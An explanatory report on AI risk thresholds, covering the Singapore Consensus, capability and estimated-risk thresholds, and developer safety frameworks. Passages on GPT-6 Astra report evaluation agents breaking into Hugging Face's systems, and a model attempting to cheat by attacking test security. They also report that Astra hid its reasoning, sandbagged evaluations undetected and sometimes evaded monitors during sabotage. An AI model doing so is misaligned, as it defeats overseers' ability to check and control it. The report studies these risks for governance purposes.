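# Risk thresholds for AI systems: how they are defined, how they are set, and what else can decide when to intervene

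## What a risk threshold is and what the Singapore Consensus says about it

A risk threshold is a limit that a developer or government sets in advance for an AI system. If someone finds that the system has crossed it, the developer must take a specific action, such as adding safeguards, restricting who can use the system, withholding its release or stopping its training. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have used such limits for decades. In AI, the term mostly applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to a few severe harms, such as help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a system.

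*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Some recent risk-management standards also count benefits as part of "risk", but the paper leaves them out of the definition and considers them when deciding how much risk to accept. A company that releases a model always accepts some risk. In the paper's illustration, this might be a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. A threshold makes the acceptable amount of risk explicit before the decision comes up.

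Koessler and colleagues argue for setting risk thresholds in advance to guard against motivated reasoning, since a company that has already measured the risk of its own model has a strong incentive to argue that the result is acceptable. Trial and error may also not be an option. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that some of the harms could be irreversible or very large, which leaves little room to learn from mistakes, and that capabilities can improve before adequate safeguards exist.

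At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies with thresholds in them. The other thirteen included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a frontier safety framework setting out when severe risks would be intolerable and what it would do to stay below that point. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The promises were voluntary, and each company was to write its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". More organisations had signed up by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI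 Safety Commitments*.

The day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the UK technology secretary said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they won't release a model, while countries would work out together where risks become severe. China took part in the discussions but is not listed as a signatory.

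### From a harm scenario to an action

The Seoul texts require a threshold and a response but don't explain the steps between them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out those steps, borrowing from industries that have managed risk for longer.

Analysts start with a harm scenario, such as one in which a criminal group uses a language model to find a flaw in a company's software, turns the flaw into an attack, and gets malware running on the company's machines. They break the scenario into steps small enough that they can estimate how likely each one is and how much a model would change that likelihood. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they trace the ways a failed valve could lead to a release of radiation.

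Next, someone decides how much of this harm is too much. Campos and colleagues call this limit a risk tolerance and prefer to state it as a number, such as less than a given percentage chance of a given amount of damage per year. Where the damage is hard to quantify, they accept a limit on the probability of a described event, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

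Testers can't measure a yearly probability directly in a laboratory, so the third step is to find a key risk indicator, a quantity they can measure that changes with the risk. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't correspond to a known level of real-world risk, so Campos and colleagues suggest using experts to choose the test's tasks. Over several rounds of questioning, a panel would work out which cybersecurity task a model has to manage to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. Tasks chosen this way make up a test whose pass mark corresponds to a change in risk, and the threshold is a value on that test.

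Then comes the finding that a model has reached the value. Since a crossing that nobody notices is useless, the testers should aim for an upper bound on what the model can do. They should put in as much effort as a real attacker would, and repeat the tests during training and after release, because users keep finding new tools and prompts that get more out of the same model. (Some models can also recognise that they are under test, which makes the finding less certain.)

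Crossing the threshold triggers a required level of protection. Campos and colleagues add a second measurable quantity, the key control indicator, which tracks how well safeguards are working, such as how often users get around a model's refusals each month or how hard it would be to steal the model. If the developer cannot reach the required level, it must stop development until it can. In their fictional example, a developer whose model solves 60% of Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, must protect the model to level 3 on a published scale of security against theft. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

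Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the minimum strength of safeguards determine the third. If *R*(*k*, *c*) is the modelled risk from a system with capability score *k* and safeguards of strength *c*, and *T* is the tolerance, the developer needs *R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*. Risk rises with *k* and falls with *c*, so setting *T* and the capability threshold also sets the minimum strength of safeguards. Campos and colleagues argue that *c* is more or less fixed for the worst outcomes because few safeguards against them exist, so a developer who wants to respect *T* is mainly choosing how capable a model to build.

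The whole approach depends on *R*, which is also its weakest part. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that it remains difficult to link capabilities to risks quantitatively with current methods. If the modelled link is wrong, a developer can stay within all its thresholds and still exceed the risk it meant to accept.

### What the Consensus contains

The Singapore Consensus uses this vocabulary and cites Campos and colleagues for its notion of key risk indicators. It is a list of research priorities in AI safety, with two editions. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. Each meeting had more than 100 participants, from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026. For each edition, a committee of well-known researchers,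 including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, circulated a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments. The contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and several government safety institutes, all writing in a personal capacity. Both editions cover only technical research and exclude AI policy research.

The Singapore Consensus introduces thresholds at the start of its first chapter, on risk assessment. It describes assessment as ranking risks and determining whether they "cross thresholds that demand specific action". The action it mentions is mitigation. It says such thresholds are often defined through measurable key risk indicators, and gives model evaluations as the example. The two editions are nearly identical up to this point, but the 2025 edition then calls thresholds "useful markers for further intervention",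 while the 2026 edition says they "serve as early warnings or red lines".

The new phrase covers two kinds of threshold. An early warning is useful only if it is set well before the danger, so that there is time to prepare safeguards, and crossing it may be acceptable. A red line rules something out altogether. A developer who treats an early warning as a red line will halt work that posed little danger, and one who treats a red line as an early warning will continue when they should have stopped. The contributors do not sort their thresholds into the two groups. A later passage of the 2025 edition already lists "red lines" alongside risk thresholds as things for researchers to develop, so the change in 2026 is better read as a shift of emphasis than as a new position. However, the 2026 edition does go on to ask for clear and operational red lines for one danger, the loss of control over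 AI systems.

Both editions give the same single example of a threshold: if a system can substantially assist malicious users in conducting cyberattacks, "this may be considered an unacceptable risk". This threshold is based on what a system can do and doesn't specify a probability or an amount of damage. To apply it, someone would have to decide what counts as substantial, presumably by comparing attackers who have the system with attackers who don't. The Singapore Consensus describes experiments of this kind, called uplift studies, elsewhere in the chapter, but it doesn't connect them to the example or suggest how much uplift would be too much.

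By 2026 the example was no longer hypothetical. The contributors report that some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk from their models, and that developers of closed models (those whose parameters, or weights, are kept within the company) have labelled some of them high-risk and added safeguards against misuse. In practice, then, developers have treated "unacceptable" as meaning unacceptable without safeguards. This works only while the developer controls the model. The contributors put open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and they consider the usual safeguards ineffective on them. A developer about to publish weights therefore mostly can't rely on adding safeguards or restricting access. It can hold back the release or remove the dangerous capability first, though how to remove it is still a research problem.

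The 2025 edition also has a section on metrology, the science of measurement, which bears directly on where thresholds are set. Current tests lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Their results may reflect quirks of the test instead of the capability, and may not carry over to real use. The Consensus argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. To illustrate with invented numbers, since the Consensus gives none, suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60 on some test, and that a measured score can be off by 15 points. A cautious developer then has to act at a measured score of 45. If better methods cut the error to 5 points, the threshold can move up to 55, and a model that scores 50 no longer triggers costly safeguards it doesn't need. A developer that finds thresholds too restrictive therefore has its own reason to pay for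 better tests.

The 2026 chapter on risk assessment has no counterpart to the earlier section on metrology, but it states that the worst behaviour testers provoke is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. This complicates the argument, because the resulting errors always underestimate the danger and repeating the same test more precisely does not reduce them. A margin also has to cover what the testers failed to find, and it is hard to know how large to make it.

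The 2026 edition adds a call for uplift studies on biological and chemical weapons, "paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". The contributors consider this urgent because several developers can no longer rule out high risk from misuse in biology, and they think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. The edition also lists "agreed risk thresholds" first among the needs that cut across every area, from cyberattacks to child safety. A threshold is practical if a tester can apply it to a real model and get an answer, and agreed if several developers or governments have accepted it. The 27 countries in Seoul had set out to produce agreed thresholds two years earlier.

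The Singapore Consensus leaves large gaps. Neither edition gives a number for any threshold or a method for choosing one. The contributors write of thresholds that "demand" action, but they don't name anyone who would make developers comply. Much of this follows from the decision to leave out policy, because how much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, which measurement can't settle. Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues both think regulators should answer that question. But the omission has a drawback, which the contributors hint at in the 2026 edition when they mention in passing that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after a model crossed an earlier threshold.

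### Why competitors might agree on a line

The Singapore Consensus gives carefully defined risk thresholds as its first example of an "area of mutual interest", meaning research or information that developers could share with competitors without much disadvantage to themselves. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards, because such work gives neither company much of an edge and no one gains from an accident. The 2026 edition adds that a few prominent incidents anywhere in the world can make the public uneasy enough to deprive everyone of the technology's benefits.

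The contributors cite Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, for the underlying analysis. Bengio is a co-author, as is Sören Mindermann, one of the Consensus's lead writers, so this is not quite independent support. Bucknall and colleagues consider what a country risks when it works with a rival on AI safety. The joint work could advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research against these dangers and find that shared protocols, in which they include determining thresholds for unacceptable risk, are one of the two easier areas. A protocol records what all the parties already know, so agreeing on it does not require anyone to hand over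 a model or a technique.

Evaluations appear harder for rivals to cooperate on. The methods that get the best performance from a model in a test can also make the model more useful, and a precise test for a dangerous capability gives a target to anyone trying to build that capability. Testing cyberattack skills may reveal sensitive information. The Consensus still considers certain risk evaluations suitable for cooperation, citing Bucknall and colleagues, who say that rivals should not avoid the subject and that some evaluations, such as tests for biased or false output, are safe to share. Tests for the severe harms that thresholds mostly address are riskier to share. Two rivals can easily agree that no model should substantially help with biological weapons, but they need a test to make that a usable threshold, and they have reason to keep the test to themselves.

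The comparison with aircraft makers also leaves out the regulator, which, as Campos and colleagues point out, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures in aviation. Boeing and Airbus share safety information under a limit that already binds them both, whereas AI developers would have to agree on the limit itself. Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols can become more political than other research, and that both states and companies have used international standard-setting to favour their own products. The argument from mutual interest is strongest for publishing a threshold, which demands little of a company. It does not address the disadvantage to a company that stops at the threshold while its competitors carry on.

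### Three quantities in which to state a threshold

Any agreement must also specify a quantity. The three main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model (training compute), what the model can do, and the estimated risk itself.

| Quantity | Example of a threshold | When it becomes known | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 10^25 floating-point operations, above which the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" | Before training, from the plan | What the model can actually do, and everything in the next row |
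| Capability | The model can provide instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Once there is a model to test | How many people would misuse it, how able they are, and how well society can defend itself |
| Estimated risk | The chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage rises by no more than a given number of percentage points | Never directly, only as an estimate | In principle nothing |

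Koessler and colleagues treat compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Thresholds closer to the harm itself better reflect what people care about, but are harder to measure against. Counting arithmetic operations is easy. Testing capabilities takes experts and time, and still misses things. Estimating risk requires assumptions about attackers, defences and chance events that have no track record yet, and Koessler and colleagues call such estimates "highly unreliable".

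They therefore give the three kinds different functions. A compute threshold is a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and they do not think it should decide whether a release goes ahead. A capability threshold is the main trigger for safeguards. A threshold on estimated risk would be the ideal test if the estimates were reliable, but for now it is best used to help set the capability thresholds. This is close to the approach in Campos and colleagues, where a tolerance for harm determines the pass mark on a test.

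These terms are used inconsistently. Koessler and colleagues use "risk threshold" only for the last kind, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, though "estimated-risk threshold" is a clearer name. Campos and colleagues call roughly the same thing a risk tolerance. The Singapore Consensus uses "risk threshold" for any threshold that requires action, including one on a test score, and OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used the term for what Koessler and colleagues call capability thresholds. The Seoul commitments were also broad, allowing companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. By the narrow definition, the one example in the Consensus is a capability threshold rather than a risk threshold. The first developers to publish frameworks had also chosen capability thresholds.

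## Deciding by what a model can do: capability thresholds

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a developer can check it before release, while it still has full control of the model and without anyone having to be harmed to produce the evidence. Capabilities are also more directly related to harm than training compute is. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed, and a threshold on training compute could miss such a change. Capabilities can also jump between releases. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on compute thresholds, although OpenAI's companion document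 for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, depends on those written into law.

A model's capabilities also determine which safeguards its developer needs. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer needs refusals and a way to catch users who get around them. If a model speeds up AI research, the first worry is that someone will steal it. For this reason, OpenAI requires only protection against theft and tampering at its lower level for AI self-improvement. Matching safeguards to capabilities in advance lets a company start building them early, and OpenAI promises to begin once a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

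Capability thresholds have spread well beyond OpenAI. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies and found that most describe capability thresholds. Eight of the policies also had conditions for halting development.

### Three developers' thresholds

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying the framework's definitions in September 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used here dates from July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses for its models, dates from April 2026. The table includes one threshold from each.

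| Developer | Threshold | Evidence | Who decides | What must follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry: compared with the tools of 2021, the model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Automated tests, with expert or laboratory studies where needed | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them | Strong security, and strong safeguards against misuse before release |
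| Anthropic | Automated research: AI progress runs at double its former pace, and automation is a plausible cause | The observed or expected pace of progress | Anthropic, with an outside review of its published report | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments and better internal attacks on its own safeguards |
| Google | Cyber uplift level 1: the model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | "Early warning" tests and expert analysis | An internal "governance function" | Stronger protection of the weights, and an approved safety case before general release |

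OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model reaches High if it significantly worsens an existing danger and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a danger with no precedent. By danger, OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The automated tests have pass marks, but a pass only indicates that the model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence together and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies, before deciding. The threshold is therefore described in words, and people have to judge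 whether a model meets it. In the scheme of Campos and colleagues, the threshold was a value on a test, which leaves much less room for disagreement once the result is known.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to take a new weapon from design to deployment, where the weapon's effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

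Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more unusual, because a developer can't test for it by giving the model a set of tasks. A model could meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the pace. The new pace must be twice both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

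Doubling here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, together equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale. At double the pace, a year brings a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, since twice the effort doesn't always produce twice the progress.

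Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It also separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two sometimes differ widely. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as those it uses at CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most likely threats.

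Google defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a path its analysts have identified. It has also set tracked capability levels below some of these, for harm that is significant but not severe. Its alert thresholds are meant to be reached early enough that a model does not reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. It can also decide that the model is still far from the critical level and move the alert threshold.

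Google considers a model that has reached none of its levels acceptable for further development and release without more analysis. If testing misses that a model has reached a level, the model can therefore be released without further analysis. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, while OpenAI's Critical level applies as soon as a model is in development.

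The three companies also set different thresholds for roughly the same danger, AI that speeds up AI research, so "not reached the threshold" means something different at each company. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months, or if it is a superhuman research agent. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Google has one level for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and another for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. A company whose pace of progress had tripled would be past Anthropic's threshold, if automation was the likely reason, but could still be short of OpenAI's. OpenAI would have to halt development at its threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic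 has no such rule.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level for cybersecurity in August 2026. A model can reach that level in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, across all levels of severity and without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

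For a model at this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard when it wrote this in 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. It based this conclusion on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it was running as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

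In a separate incident in July, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the two events affected the same research systems, and it is hard to tell which of OpenAI's later precautions came from the threshold and which from the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, mentions both as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in some training. By then some work on Astra met the new requirements and was going ahead, but much of the rest was still on hold.

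OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

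All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and it covers less than the threshold does, which requires success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge that a model capable of these attacks could carry out many others. That seems reasonable, and a developer has little to gain from exaggerating a danger that obliges it to delay a product. An outsider would have more reason to question a finding, on equally limited evidence, that a model falls below the threshold.

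In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model in the middle of a task.

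OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, calling it the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". OpenAI limited what Astra would do for most users, and gave only a small group of testers its most advanced cybersecurity features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported this plan two days earlier.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which weakens one of these safeguards. Astra was better at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to avoid detection, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes get past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI replies that this happened mainly when testers asked for it, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break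 safety restrictions. That is a fair point about ordinary use, but it means OpenAI is relying more on the model's good behaviour and less on its own ability to catch bad behaviour.

Whether OpenAI did what its framework required depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI complied only in part, since some training and evaluation of Astra continued. If it began on 1 September, there was almost nothing left to halt, because OpenAI declared that day both that the Critical level had been reached and that the safeguards were sufficient. The framework's wording allows the later date, as it ties the halt to a model having the Critical capability. For models that OpenAI merely expects to reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, which OpenAI added in August.

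The missing standard is harder to excuse. OpenAI's announcements describe many individual safeguards and their test results, but they don't set out a general Critical standard that someone could have used to judge in advance whether Astra's protections would pass. The company also didn't announce a new version of the framework before it made the finding. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. The threshold did lead OpenAI to delay the model and strengthen its protections, but OpenAI worked out how much protection was enough when it already had the model.

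OpenAI has given the same rating to at least one more model. In November it applied it to GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, and released the model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Vetting customers provides much of the protection that refusals provide for Astra. By then OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

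Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its policy for CB-1 is to maintain or improve the protections it already has, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and exemptions for trusted users, so finding that another model has reached CB-1 places little extra burden on the company. The judgement that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, meaning that it could not take the place of a world-leading specialist, matters more and is harder to prove.

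### Reaching a threshold and failing to rule it out

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning its evidence was no longer good enough to show that the model was below that level. In September, it claimed to have evidence that Astra had reached it. These are different kinds of finding, and they usually come from different tests.

Suppose that a threshold is defined by a capability *C*. Testers can look for an easier task *E* that any model with *C* could do. If a model fails at *E*, it doesn't have *C*, so the developer can rule out that it has reached the threshold. If the model succeeds, it might have *C*. To show that it does, testers need a task *H* so demanding that only a model with *C* could do it. If a model can do *E* but has not done *H*, the developer can neither confirm nor rule out that it has reached the threshold.

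Easy tasks take little work to set and mark, so developers can quickly rule out that a weak model has reached a threshold. As models improve, they pass all the easy tests, and developers then need expert assessments like the ones OpenAI ran on Astra. A model's failure at *E* rules out the threshold only if the testers elicited its best performance, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

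Anthropic reached this point with automated research in early 2026, under an earlier version of its threshold. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's version history that it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold but was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. Because the assessments had become more subjective than the company liked, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

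Developers have found other ways to act on the uncertainty. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model that came close needed stronger safeguards even if nobody had shown that it crossed one. Google includes the uncertainty in the definition of its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level once it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

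Adding safeguards before a dangerous capability is proven makes sense when a mistake would do great damage. Let *q* be the chance that the model has the capability, *L* the expected damage if a model with the capability is released without safeguards, and *c* the cost of safeguards that would prevent the damage. The safeguards are worth having if *qL* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*L*. If the expected damage is a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, any chance above 1% justifies them.

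OpenAI warned, though, that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. In the longer term, a developer may be unable to rule out a threshold for any of its new models. The threshold then no longer separates one model from another, and the developer needs a higher one or a different way of deciding when to intervene.

### The objection from likelihood

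The calculation above assumed that *L*, the expected damage, was known, but a capability test does not provide it. A test can show that a model could help someone carry out an attack, but not how many people would try or how often they would succeed against the defences they would meet. This is the main objection to capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety standards in other fields make probability part of risk, but that a capability threshold usually does not specify it.

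The expected harm that a model adds in a year is roughly *n* × Δ*p* × *d*, where *n* is the number of people who try to cause the harm, Δ*p* is how much the model raises each person's chance of success, and *d* is the damage from one success. Capability tests mostly provide evidence about Δ*p*.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. Suppose that 1,000 people with basic training try to use a weapon each year, that a model just past CB-1 raises each one's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, and that a success kills 1,000 people. The model then adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Now suppose that five well-funded teams try to build a new weapon each year, that a model just past CB-2 raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, and that a success kills a million people. This model adds 50,000 expected deaths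 a year, but if only one such team tries every ten years, it adds 1,000. A developer with both thresholds could therefore be tolerating fifty times as much risk at one as at the other, or the same amount at both, and its capability tests would give the same results in either case.

The same problem arises across domains. OpenAI uses the label High both for a model that can help novices create known biological threats and for a model that is as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a good mid-career engineer. It treats the research level as a milestone by which it should have made progress on safety. Nobody would expect such different capabilities to carry the same risk, but the shared label can give the impression that they do.

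Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that the objection requires numbers that nobody has. Koessler and colleagues, who would prefer to reason from risk, consider current estimates too unreliable to base decisions on. In the example, the result depended on whether five teams try each year or one team tries each decade, and there is no record to check. OpenAI makes a related point, that for new kinds of severe harm a developer may need significant safeguards against something that has never happened. A company that wants to release a model could also choose a low figure for *n* that would be hard to prove wrong, whereas it would have less room to dispute a successful attack on a hardened browser.

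They can also point out that developers consider likelihood at other stages of their frameworks. OpenAI sets thresholds only where there is a plausible path from the model to the harm. Once a model crosses one, the company assesses the risk that would remain with safeguards in place. At the same stage, Google considers how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. On this view, a threshold only marks the point at which a developer has to start assessing likelihood.

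This is a good defence of capability thresholds as a trigger. A developer doesn't need to know the yearly probability of an attack to see that a model which can break into well-defended systems needs better protection. The argument works less well for the decision to release. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which it admits will often involve some subjective analysis. Neither company's framework sets a limit on how large that risk can be. Each company therefore decides this after it has built the model and wants to sell it, when Koessler and colleagues expect motivated reasoning to be strongest. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of tests, but it didn't say how likely a severe attack remained, or whether it would have accepted the same likelihood for a biological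 weapon.

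## Deciding by how much harm is expected: thresholds on estimated risk

Capability thresholds don't account for how likely harm is. This can make them too strict, for example if the people who would misuse a model can't get access to it. A developer could address this by stating in advance what likelihood of a given amount of harm it won't accept. Koessler and colleagues argued for such limits in 2024, when no frontier AI company appeared to have one.

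The severity in an estimated-risk threshold can be an amount of harm, such as 1,000 deaths, or an event that could lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Analysts can usually estimate the likelihood of an event more easily than the likelihood of an amount of harm, because they don't have to predict what happens after the event. But deciding what likelihood to accept is harder for an event, because it depends on how much harm the event would do.

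### A worked example

Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that analysts expect five attempts each year and estimate that a new model would raise each attempt's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Chances this small can be added together, so the model would add about 5 in 10,000 a year, five times the limit.

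The developer then adds safeguards. If they stop 90% of the help that the model would give attackers, the added risk falls to 0.5 in 10,000 and the model is within the limit. If they stop only 70%, the added risk is 1.5 in 10,000, which is still too high. In general, let *T* be the limit, *n* the number of attempts a year, Δ*p* the amount by which the model raises each attempt's chance of success, and *s* the share of that help which safeguards stop. The model is within the limit if

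*n* × Δ*p* × (1 − *s*) ≤ *T*

and in this case the safeguards have to stop at least 80% of the help.

The same formula gives a capability threshold. With no safeguards, *s* is zero, so the model is within the limit if Δ*p* is at most *T*/*n*, or 1 in 50,000 per attempt. A model that helps more than this needs safeguards. A difference of 1 in 50,000 is too small to measure directly. If 50,000 volunteers attempted the task with the model's help and another 50,000 without it, the expected difference would be one success. Analysts would have to break the attack into steps on which the model makes a larger difference, and then estimate how the steps combine.

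The result also depends heavily on *n*. With one attempt a year, the model is exactly at the limit and needs no safeguards, but with twenty, the safeguards have to stop 95% of the model's help.

A developer also can't read *s* directly off a refusal test. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% doesn't mean that its safeguards stop 91.5% of the help, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten tries would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban users who keep trying, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Estimating *s* from a refusal rate therefore requires assumptions about how persistent attackers are and how quickly the developer would catch them.

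### Limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several industries where regulators already base decisions on estimated risk. The table lists four of these limits in the paper's units.

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No separate limit given |
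| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year ("broadly acceptable") |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

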